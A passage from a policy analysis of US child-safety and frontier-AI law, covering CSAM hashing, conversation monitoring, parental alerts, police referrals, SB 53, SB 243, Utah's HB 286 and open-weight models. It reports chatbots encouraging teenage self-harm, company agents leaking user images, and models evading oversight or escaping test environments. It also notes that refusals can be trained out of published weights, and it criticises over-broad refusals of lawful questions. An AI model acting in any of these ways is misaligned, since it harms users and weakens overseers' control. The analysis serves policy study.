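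New York can argue that its law burdens adults even less, because they need an age check only to use particular features. That argument is strongest for sexual conversation, where *Paxton* helps most, and weaker for emotional dependency, because New York would have to persuade a court that it is restricting a manipulative design rather than a kind of conversation.

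## Filtering and monitoring what people say to AI systems

An age check controls who uses a chatbot, but not what they tell it or how it answers. Child-protection groups want companies to monitor both sides of these conversations for signs of abuse, self-harm and sexual content. Civil-liberties groups object that this means reading private conversations. AI safety groups mostly stayed out of the argument over age checks, but they have more in common with child-protection groups on monitoring, because AI companies also read conversations to catch people seeking help with weapons or hacking.

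### How companies detect harmful material

The oldest method finds only files already identified as CSAM, so it misses new photographs and newly generated AI images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) shares lists of fingerprints, called hashes, computed from known images and videos. When a user uploads a picture, the company computes its hash and checks it against the list. A cryptographic hash almost never matches the wrong file, but it changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone can defeat it by cropping the picture. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, changes little when someone resizes the picture. The company treats two similar hashes as a match, which catches more copies but occasionally flags the wrong picture.

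To detect new material, companies use classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text or image is to be, for example, sexual content involving a child. The company chooses the score at which it acts. Classifiers often make mistakes because they lack context. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and Google reported him and closed his account. It kept the account closed even after the police cleared him.

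Text is even harder to filter, because a novelist and a would-be attacker can type the same sentence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several. To find such patterns, a company has to keep old conversations and link them to one person.

Staff then review what the software flags. At OpenAI, they see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's earlier behaviour, and they can dismiss the case, pass it on for investigation or ban the user. Staff correct many of the software's mistakes, but they have to read users' private conversations to do so.

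Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and in 1,000 of them someone is seriously planning violence. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would have to read more than a hundred harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Raising the threshold for flagging would spare many innocent users from review, but the company would miss more of the plans.

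US companies must report CSAM to NCMEC, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that police needed one to open images that Google had reported based only on a hash match, since no Google employee had looked at them. Other appeals courts have ruled the opposite way.

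### Why a chatbot company can read what an encrypted messenger can't

End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading the texts it carries between two people. Encryption also protects a message on its way to a chatbot company, but the company can normally read it on arrival, because the model runs on the company's computers and needs readable text to produce an answer. A law that requires monitoring of chatbots therefore doesn't force anyone to weaken encryption, which was the main fear about the EARN IT Act.

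Companies can't read every conversation people have with AI systems. Someone who runs a model on a home computer sends nothing to a company. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple's own staff can't see the requests. If chatbot companies used that design for everything, their reviewers would have nothing to read, so a law requiring human review would in effect forbid the design.

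Client-side scanning is the proposed way to check content on encrypted messengers. The user's phone checks a picture or message before encrypting it. Apple announced a version in 2021, in which iPhones would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of CSAM hashes. Apple's staff would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches. Within weeks, outside researchers had extracted the hashing software and made harmless images that produced the same hash as unrelated ones. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

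Fourteen cryptographers and security researchers, among them Hal Abelson and Ross Anderson, set out the objections in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Encryption does little good if software scans the message before encrypting it. The phone's owner can't inspect the list of forbidden hashes, because publishing it would help criminals, so a government could add the hash of a political leaflet without the owner knowing. Criminals can also test pictures against the scanner on their own phones until one gets through.

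The Heat Initiative, the child-protection group now suing AI companies, campaigned for Apple to revive CSAM detection in iCloud. Its complaint was reasonable, since Apple reports very little CSAM compared with companies that scan. The cryptographers' worry about a secret list is partly about what governments might do later, and companies have scanned unencrypted uploads for years without most democracies using the lists for political purposes. But no technical barrier would stop a government from extending a scanner on the phone to material the owner never meant to share.

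### Blocking what the model says

A company can also use filters to stop requests before they reach the model or check answers before the user sees them. Tech Coalition, an industry body, recommends both against AI-generated CSAM. Few people defend a right to generate CSAM. The disputes are about filtering material on sex, health and suicide, where much of what a filter might block is lawful and some of it is useful.

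Child-protection groups mainly want companies to block sexual role-play with minors and encouragement of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Several bills would require some of this. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced one in June 2026. It would prohibit chatbots from encouraging these harms, criminal activity "or other harmful conduct", according to Curtis' one-page summary, *SAFE KIDS Act*. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), seems narrower, because its definition of a covered harm begins with reasonably foreseeable physical harm, sexual exploitation or threats of violence that using the chatbot proximately caused. Another bill, from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would forbid romantic exchanges with minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

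Civil-liberties groups repeat the objection they made to KOSA, that fear of liability leads companies to block lawful speech. A company would usually risk no penalty if its chatbot refused to explain contraception to a 16-year-old. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made this argument about the CHAT Act, an earlier bill on companion chatbots, and compared the likely result to the Chinese model DeepSeek's censorship of Tiananmen Square. The comparison is overdone, since the bill did not order companies to suppress political speech. But the incentive to block lawful speech is real, and Congress has sometimes responded to this concern. Roll Call reported that the original GUARD Act would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, and that the Judiciary Committee softened this provision.

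OpenAI tightened its filters in October 2026 without any such law. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, including which weapons the attacker used, even if the details are available elsewhere online. It will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when their questions look harmless. These rules deny lawful information to a historian of terrorism or a teenager in a shooting club, and OpenAI says the limits on past attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking.

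Filters can be fairly precise when the forbidden subject is narrow. In a 2025 test of classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic found that the share of workaround attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A filter for suicide would be harder to get right. Many people who mention suicide want to talk about it and few want instructions, and a wrong refusal harms them more than it harms a chemistry student who can look the answer up in a textbook. A 15-year-old who gets a refusal and a telephone number may have nobody else she is willing to tell.

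The amended CHATBOT Act takes some account of this. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene content or "materially assisting suicide". Obscenity is a legal category that excludes sex education, and letting someone talk about suicide isn't materially assisting it. A cautious company could still block these subjects entirely, but it would have a decent defence if it didn't. Ambrose prefers to give parents filters that they can adjust.

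### What parents would see

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced in April, is mainly meant to let parents supervise their children's use of chatbots. It would require a "family account" for every child under 13 whom a company knows about. When a company sought a parent's consent for a teenager's account, it would have to offer a family account too. If the parent consented but declined the family account, the controls on time, notifications and rewards would stay at their most protective settings. With a family account, a parent could read a full record of the child's conversations, use tools that analyse the record "at scale", and receive an alert when the child tried to get round the controls.

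The Senate Commerce Committee amended the bill to require companies to tell parents about suicide risk, then approved it in August. The bill's sponsors describe this requirement differently. Senator John Curtis says companies must notify a parent "as soon as feasibly possible" if a minor asks about committing suicide. In remarks the committee published, its chairman, Ted Cruz, said the requirement covers only minors with a linked family account. Under his version, a company wouldn't have to identify the parents of a teenager without one.

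Parents argue that a company that knows their child is in danger should tell them. In their lawsuit, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody warned them. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), the text of Markey's privacy bill, states in its findings that a third of teenagers have chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation. If that is right, suicidal children may often tell only a chatbot.

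The same finding also supports the other side, because teenagers may choose a chatbot because their parents can't listen in. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), EFF objects that the bill would have companies build the same monitoring for a high-school senior as for an eight-year-old. It also warns about what would happen to the records in a family dispute, or if someone else got into the account. If a girl asked a chatbot whether what her father does to her is abuse, he could read the question, withdraw his consent and close her account, because the family-account provisions in the April text contain no exception for her. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew faces a similar risk.

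Most parents aren't abusive, and a rule designed only for abusive homes would leave many frightened parents uninformed. But a company can warn a parent without handing over a transcript. OpenAI says parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can't read the conversations. If its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, it may tell the parents only what they need to keep the child safe. The SAFE KIDS Act summary is closer to OpenAI's approach than to the CHATBOT Act. It calls for notice when a child faces "an imminent risk of serious harm" and mentions no right to read everything.

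Even a short alert to a parent can endanger a child if that parent is causing the distress. In April 2026 OpenAI was preparing a feature that lets an adult choose a trusted contact for the company to notify. Extending it to teenagers would let a girl with a violent father name an aunt or a school counsellor. But the company would then be withholding information from a parent, which the CHATBOT Act's sponsors want to prevent.

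Alerts to parents also have to work. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, part of Common Sense Media's testing programme, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Timing may partly explain the missing eating-disorder alerts, because NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had yet to add them. It can't explain the missing suicide alerts, which OpenAI had offered since the previous year. OpenAI's reviewers may have judged that the messages fell short of acute distress, but that would hardly reassure a parent who had linked accounts to get such alerts.

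ARI and Encode endorsed the CHATBOT Act, alongside the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the American Principles Project. This is the clearest case of AI safety groups opposing EFF over monitoring. The bill also limits addictive features and advertising, so the two groups' endorsements don't show that they value parents' access to transcripts. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the bill would lock every company into one design.

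### Watching for weapons, hacking and violence

AI safety groups have a more direct interest in monitoring adults. Labs can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, but people find ways around refusals, so labs also monitor conversations for attempts to get such help. OpenAI described its method when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the answers are dangerous. Staff may review the account, ban it and, in extreme cases, tell the police.

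The labs' own reports show how much they can learn by monitoring conversations. In 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and later a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used it against about 30 targets. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes OpenAI's account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, which drew on status reports the user had asked ChatGPT to edit. OpenAI could read a more sympathetic user's work in the same way, such as a journalist's draft or a lawyer's memo, and users have to trust its rules about when it does so.

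Monitoring for weapons differs from monitoring for children's safety in ways that matter to civil-liberties groups. It doesn't depend on anyone's age, so it creates no pressure for age checks. The dangerous topics are also rarer, and families usually don't learn of the monitoring. But the software still has to scan adults' conversations as well as children's, and a biology student's questions can resemble an attacker's. AI safety groups seldom campaign for labs to read more chats, but many of the safeguards they want labs to maintain would be much weaker if labs couldn't read them.

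The best-known decision about whether to report a user to the police concerned a mass shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 police alleged that Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025.

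O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main facts in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software detected the account, and staff considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

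Some retellings go beyond this. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, says that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations multiple times and that the company never contacted police. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention repeated flags, and police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). Owen and Hayes are right on the most important point, that OpenAI told nobody while there was still time to act.

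OpenAI's monitoring found the account eight months early, so any failure was in the company's decision afterwards. OpenAI hasn't published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how alarming they would have looked without hindsight. The company has since concluded that its threshold was too high. O'Leary wrote that it would refer the account under its revised rules, which no longer expect a user to spell out a target, means and timing. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

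A lower threshold means more referrals, and some will concern people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. One case OpenAI cited involved a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If a life was at stake, the referral was plainly right, but the lawyer's complaint still deserves an answer because a threat can read differently if the chatbot was leading a role-play.

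| Monitoring | Purpose | Published scale | Retention | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM detection at OpenAI | Stop and report child abuse | 126,597 reports, January to June 2026 | One year for reported material, under federal law | NCMEC, then police |
| Distress alerts at OpenAI | Prevent suicide and self-harm | No count | No period in its April policy | Parents with linked accounts, without a transcript |
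| Referrals over violence at OpenAI | Prevent attacks | More than 200, July to September 2026 | No period in its April policy | Police |
| Misuse monitoring at Anthropic | Stop help with weapons and hacking | Selected cases | Up to two years for flagged conversations, under its 2025 policy | Anthropic's staff; sometimes authorities and victims |
| Family accounts in the April CHATBOT Act | Let parents supervise | Every known under-13, and teenagers whose parents opt in | No period set | Parents, with a full record |

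### Warrants, deletion and published counts

Civil-liberties groups have long argued that police should need a warrant to read stored messages. OpenAI's policy is to ask US authorities for one before handing over the content of chats. It received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. In the following six months it received 146. A warrant rule covers these requests, but it wouldn't have applied to the Brazilian farmer, because OpenAI volunteered the information. To limit such referrals, a legislature would have to set a legal threshold for making them, and after Tumbler Ridge most of the political pressure is for a lower threshold.

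Deleting conversations quickly would protect people from hackers and lawyers as well as the police. EFF warns that the CHATBOT Act's family accounts would create a "permanent, centralized record" that would attract hackers and lawyers. The April text sets no date for deleting the record, though it doesn't say the record must be permanent. EFF's worry about litigation has a precedent in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. In 2025 the court ordered the company to preserve even chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for months. Stored data can also leak through a company's own AI agents. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its agents had posted 53 ChatGPT user images online, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

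Quick deletion conflicts with what both other camps want. A parent can't read a record that has been deleted, and a lab that deletes conversations after a day can't notice that someone has been asking about pathogens for a month. Senators had a narrower version of this argument in August over Markey's privacy bill, which limits how long a chatbot may remember a minor's conversations. Liu reports that Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer period, for instance to help a child learn a language, and that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children. A workable compromise might be to delete ordinary conversations soon and keep only flagged ones for longer, roughly as Anthropic's policy does. This protects most users, but not those a classifier wrongly flags.

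Some child-protection groups already accept strict privacy rules for chatbots. Fairplay, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America jointly back a privacy-first model bill, which a Vermont legislator has introduced. EFF would rather have regulators enforce existing law on children's privacy and deceptive products. It would also let parents who want family accounts choose services that offer them. That would leave the decision with each family but wouldn't help a child whose parents don't know such services exist.

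Publishing counts of referrals and account bans should be the easiest limit to agree on, because it doesn't restrict what companies can detect. The SAFE KIDS Act would require independent audits of child safety and a system for reporting incidents, and AI safety groups have spent years asking labs for similar disclosure about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has promised a report on violence and other safety issues every six months, starting in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to publishing how many referrals it makes in each country or how many accounts it bans.

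## Which AI systems a law covers: harm to children or dangerous capability

A law that requires audits or incident reports has to define which AI systems it covers. Child-protection laws usually define them by who uses a product and how it affects those users, while frontier laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model, the size of its developer, or what the model can do in tests. Frontier laws don't require checking users' ages, so civil-liberties groups have little reason to object to them on privacy grounds. But a law written for one kind of harm can leave the other almost completely uncovered.

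### Computation, revenue and fifty victims

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). That total includes any operations the developer later uses to fine-tune the model, or train it further to change what it does.

Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each model it releases, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. A start-up that has raised billions from investors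 but has almost no revenue is exempt from these additional duties.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. If 60 teenagers killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, their deaths would probably not qualify, because no single incident would have had enough victims.

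New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, which combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amendments take effect in January 2027.

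The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

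AI safety groups worry about dangerous models, but neither state uses a model's demonstrated danger to decide whether its law applies. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and the developer needs to know by then which rules apply. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how easily this can be determined, and whether outsiders can verify it. The amount of computation used to train a model meets all three criteria fairly well.

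Once a large developer is covered, it must define its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which extra safety duties begin. It must also test its models against them and describe the precautions it takes. The law therefore uses computation to determine which companies it covers, but gives each company wide discretion over which abilities call for more care. The computation threshold will also become outdated as developers learn to get more ability out of less training. In SB 53's findings, the legislature concedes that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

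### One user is enough

Two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which is meant to address what an analysis for legislators, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), calls "emotional manipulation risks". The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that have a natural-language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters that can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or anything outside the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

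SB 243 applies to any "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It sets no minimum for computation, revenue or number of users, so two people renting a model have the same obligations as OpenAI. The chatbot can't engage with any user unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Unlike the law's rules on break reminders and sexual material, this duty doesn't depend on knowing that the user is a minor.

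A single injured person can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. RAISE gives victims no right to sue, and the state attorney general enforces it.

### Four systems under both kinds of law

| System | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 243 | What the laws miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading general model, offered as a chatbot | Covered, for catastrophic risk | Probably covered | Harms to a child other than those SB 243 lists |
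| A companion app built on a small model | Not covered | Covered | Misuse of the model for anything but companionship |
| An old image generator that someone has altered to make abuse images | Not covered | Not covered | The model altogether |
| A research model never released to the public | Covered above 10^26 operations, with the heavier duties only for large developers | Not covered | Models below the threshold; most risks at developers with little revenue |

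A general assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot in California, because SB 243 applies based on what a system can do and many people use assistants for more than work. Both kinds of law then apply to the same product but overlap little. If the assistant coaches a 15-year-old girl to starve herself, the frontier laws don't cover it, and SB 243 helps only if a court treats an eating disorder as self-harm.

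The companion app is the clearest example of a product that the frontier laws don't cover, and building it on a bigger model may do little to change that. If the app's maker rents a leading model, the lab that trained the model has to manage catastrophic risks, but not the personality that the app gives it. If the maker downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it, it probably still isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition refers to the computing power that the developer itself used.

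SB 243 doesn't cover the unreleased research model, which has no operator and no users. Here AI safety groups have the stronger argument for basing coverage on the model, because a system that nobody outside the lab can talk to might still break into another company's computers. SB 53 requires large developers to assess that kind of danger, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A developer must also report when a model deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public may learn little from these assessments and reports, because the internal-use summaries are confidential and a developer has to publish a report only when it deploys the model.

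Neither kind of law covers the image generator, because it doesn't hold conversations or keep up relationships, and someone who runs it at home isn't offering a platform. Criminal law can still apply to the person who makes the images.

### How far below the threshold an image generator can be

Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, shows how large the gap in computation is. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published by CompVis, the research group that developed the generator, lists 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for version 1. This must be the total across all chips, since 150,000 hours of elapsed time would be 17 years. Divided among the 256 chips listed in the card, it comes to about 24 days.

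An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision usual for such training. That figure comes from Nvidia's specifications and not from the model card. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, so suppose it achieved 30% of the maximum:

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations

The threshold of 10^26 is about 2,000 times higher. The 30% is an assumption, but even at 100% the threshold would still be about 600 times higher.

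A legislature could lower the threshold by a factor of 2,000, but the law would then cover many harmless models. If an A100 costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of this size costs $300,000, which a university department or small company might be able to afford. Those developers would have to publish reports meant for the makers of the most powerful systems, although a stated aim in SB 53's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. People who alter an old model add so little computation that any threshold low enough to cover the alteration by itself would also cover many hobbyists.

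The duties would also be the wrong ones, because a plan for preventing help with biological weapons does not stop someone from making abuse images. The model card includes a more relevant warning that the training data contained adult material and was unfit for use in products without further safety measures. Rules on training data, or on distributing altered models, would address the problem much more directly than rules on computation.

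### Utah's attempt to cover both

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, tried to address both kinds of harm in one bill in January 2026. His HB 286, Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used essentially the same thresholds as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. Those running a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users would also have needed a child protection plan.

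The bill would have required a company to plan for the foreseeable risk that its chatbot would treat even one minor in a way that, from a person, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. This applied to chatbots running on any of the company's general-purpose models, however small, so the largest companies' chatbots would not have been exempt because their models used less computation.

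Companies would have had 15 days to report an incident of either kind. Employees who reported a serious danger to the public or to a minor would have been legally protected from retaliation, and could have sued for twice their lost pay if their employer retaliated. The maximum fine would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

HB 286 did not require age checks. To report an incident involving a minor, a company would almost certainly have had to learn that the user was a minor, but it could have written and followed the plan without knowing any particular user's age. EFF's main objection to child-safety bills would therefore have been much weaker against HB 286 than against the GUARD Act.

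HB 286 would not have covered a small company's companion app, even if a thirteen-year-old used it, because both plans the bill required applied only to large frontier developers. Fiefia's second bill, HB 438 (Utah Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026), would regulate operators of companion chatbots, with additional safety requirements for those that serve minors.

The Secure AI Project and Encode praised HB 286 in its launch announcement, Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, which credits child-safety groups with helping to shape the bill. The announcement also cites a survey in which 90% of Utah voters supported requiring developers to adopt protocols that manage critical risks and protect children. Because the question combined the two aims, the result doesn't show which of them voters cared about. Cabrera (2026), in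 *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*, reports that a House committee backed the bill unanimously and that the online-safety campaign group ParentsRISE! called it "the bare minimum".

On 12 February the White House sent Utah's leaders a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which argued in a single sentence that the bill was "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. Officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill without proposing any changes, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After the memo, the Republican majority leader moved to set the bill aside on the House floor, and it never had a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). When HB 286 died on 6 March, HB 438 had already passed the House, and a senator had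 proposed another version of HB 438 the day before.

HB 286 failed despite its provisions on children. KUER (2026), a Utah radio station, pointed out that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* defended the measure as a child-safety bill, but Utah's Republican leaders talked about national security. House Speaker Mike Schultz told reporters that he could understand the administration's concerns about states legislating on it. The bill's Senate sponsor said that the White House had raised national security too, but he didn't explain how.

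These remarks suggest that the bill failed because of its frontier provisions, and that the child protection plan failed with it. The comparison with HB 438 supports this reading, since the two bills had the same sponsor and went through the same legislature in the same weeks. But the White House never gave its reasons, and it might have objected to any bill that resembled California's. Later critics of joined bills have evidence beyond this one case.

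### The federal frontier bills leave children out

Members of Congress put forward three proposals on frontier AI in the second half of 2026. The sponsors do not mention child safety or age checks in their descriptions of any of the three.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill began as one part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since put forward a revised version.

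In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In their announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs complained about companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She also said states could adopt stronger protections.

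Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Targeted News Service carried the announcement, whose headline and summary concern only "the most advanced" and most dangerous AI development. An announcement can leave out a minor clause, so one of the three texts might still include a provision on children, but clearly none of the sponsors wants to be known for it.

Schiff cares about chatbots and children as well as frontier AI, but he has put the two subjects into different bills. He is also a sponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he cites Congress's failure on social media as a reason to regulate frontier AI.

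### One bill or two

Fiefia argued for addressing child safety and public safety together because companies can use the same procedure for both. He told a Utah committee that he was asking companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report what went wrong. According to the launch announcement, most large developers had already promised to write safety plans, so the bill would mainly hold them to that promise. Deseret News (2026) quotes him as saying that HB 286 and his chatbot bill "come from the same place", because AI was shaping children's lives before the rules had caught up.

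On the House floor, Fiefia cited the death of a teenager named Adam, apparently Adam Raine, and blamed a company, saying it had rushed out its product to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. If that is true, the case for one bill covering both harm to children and dangerous capability is fairly good. A company that cuts testing short could miss a danger to one teenager and a danger to thousands of people for the same reason, and an employee who noticed either would need the same protection.

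Those who draft separate bills emphasise that different companies cause the different harms. Franklin said that the FRONTIER Act "recognizes that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and described it as aimed at a handful of companies. Covering so few companies makes sense for catastrophic risk, at least for now, but not for companion apps, which almost anyone can build. If a legislature applied SB 243's trigger to everything, even a two-person app company would have to plan for catastrophic risks such as nuclear terrorism.

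AI safety groups have not committed to either a combined law or separate ones. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which backed HB 286, had also sponsored SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and California passed its chatbot law separately. HB 286 was less unified than it looked, because it had two definitions of risk and two plans, and its two parts shared mainly the reporting, penalties and whistleblower rules. Utah could have closed the bill's largest gap by requiring the child protection plan from any company whose chatbot had a million users, whoever had trained the model. That would still have left out the smallest apps, and legislators would have had to argue with many more companies.

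## Models that anyone can download

Age checks, filters and monitoring depend on a company running the model and seeing who uses it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers without an account, so nobody checks their age. Their conversations stay on those computers, where no reviewer can read them and no software will alert a parent. Filters that ran on the developer's servers don't come with the download. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it further to remove those refusals.

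Publication is also irreversible. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user overnight, but there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" of a published model, according to the 2025 International AI Safety Report (quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of safeguards for open-weight models by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had published, from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Other people uploaded copies, and everyone who had already downloaded the model still had it.

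Child-protection and AI safety groups both have reason to worry about this, but the models that worry them are mostly different ones.

### The evidence on abuse images

In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding CSAM in LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion links to captioned web images that was used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel started with links that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe, compared the images with hashes of known CSAM, and had child-protection organisations confirm many of the matches. He identified 3,226 suspected entries. The true number was probably higher, since many links no longer worked and matching against known hashes misses new images. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in 2024, but models already trained on the old one stayed in circulation.

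Fewer than one in a million entries were suspected abuse material, so they can't fully explain why image generators can produce it. A model that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from lawful adult pornography can combine the two.

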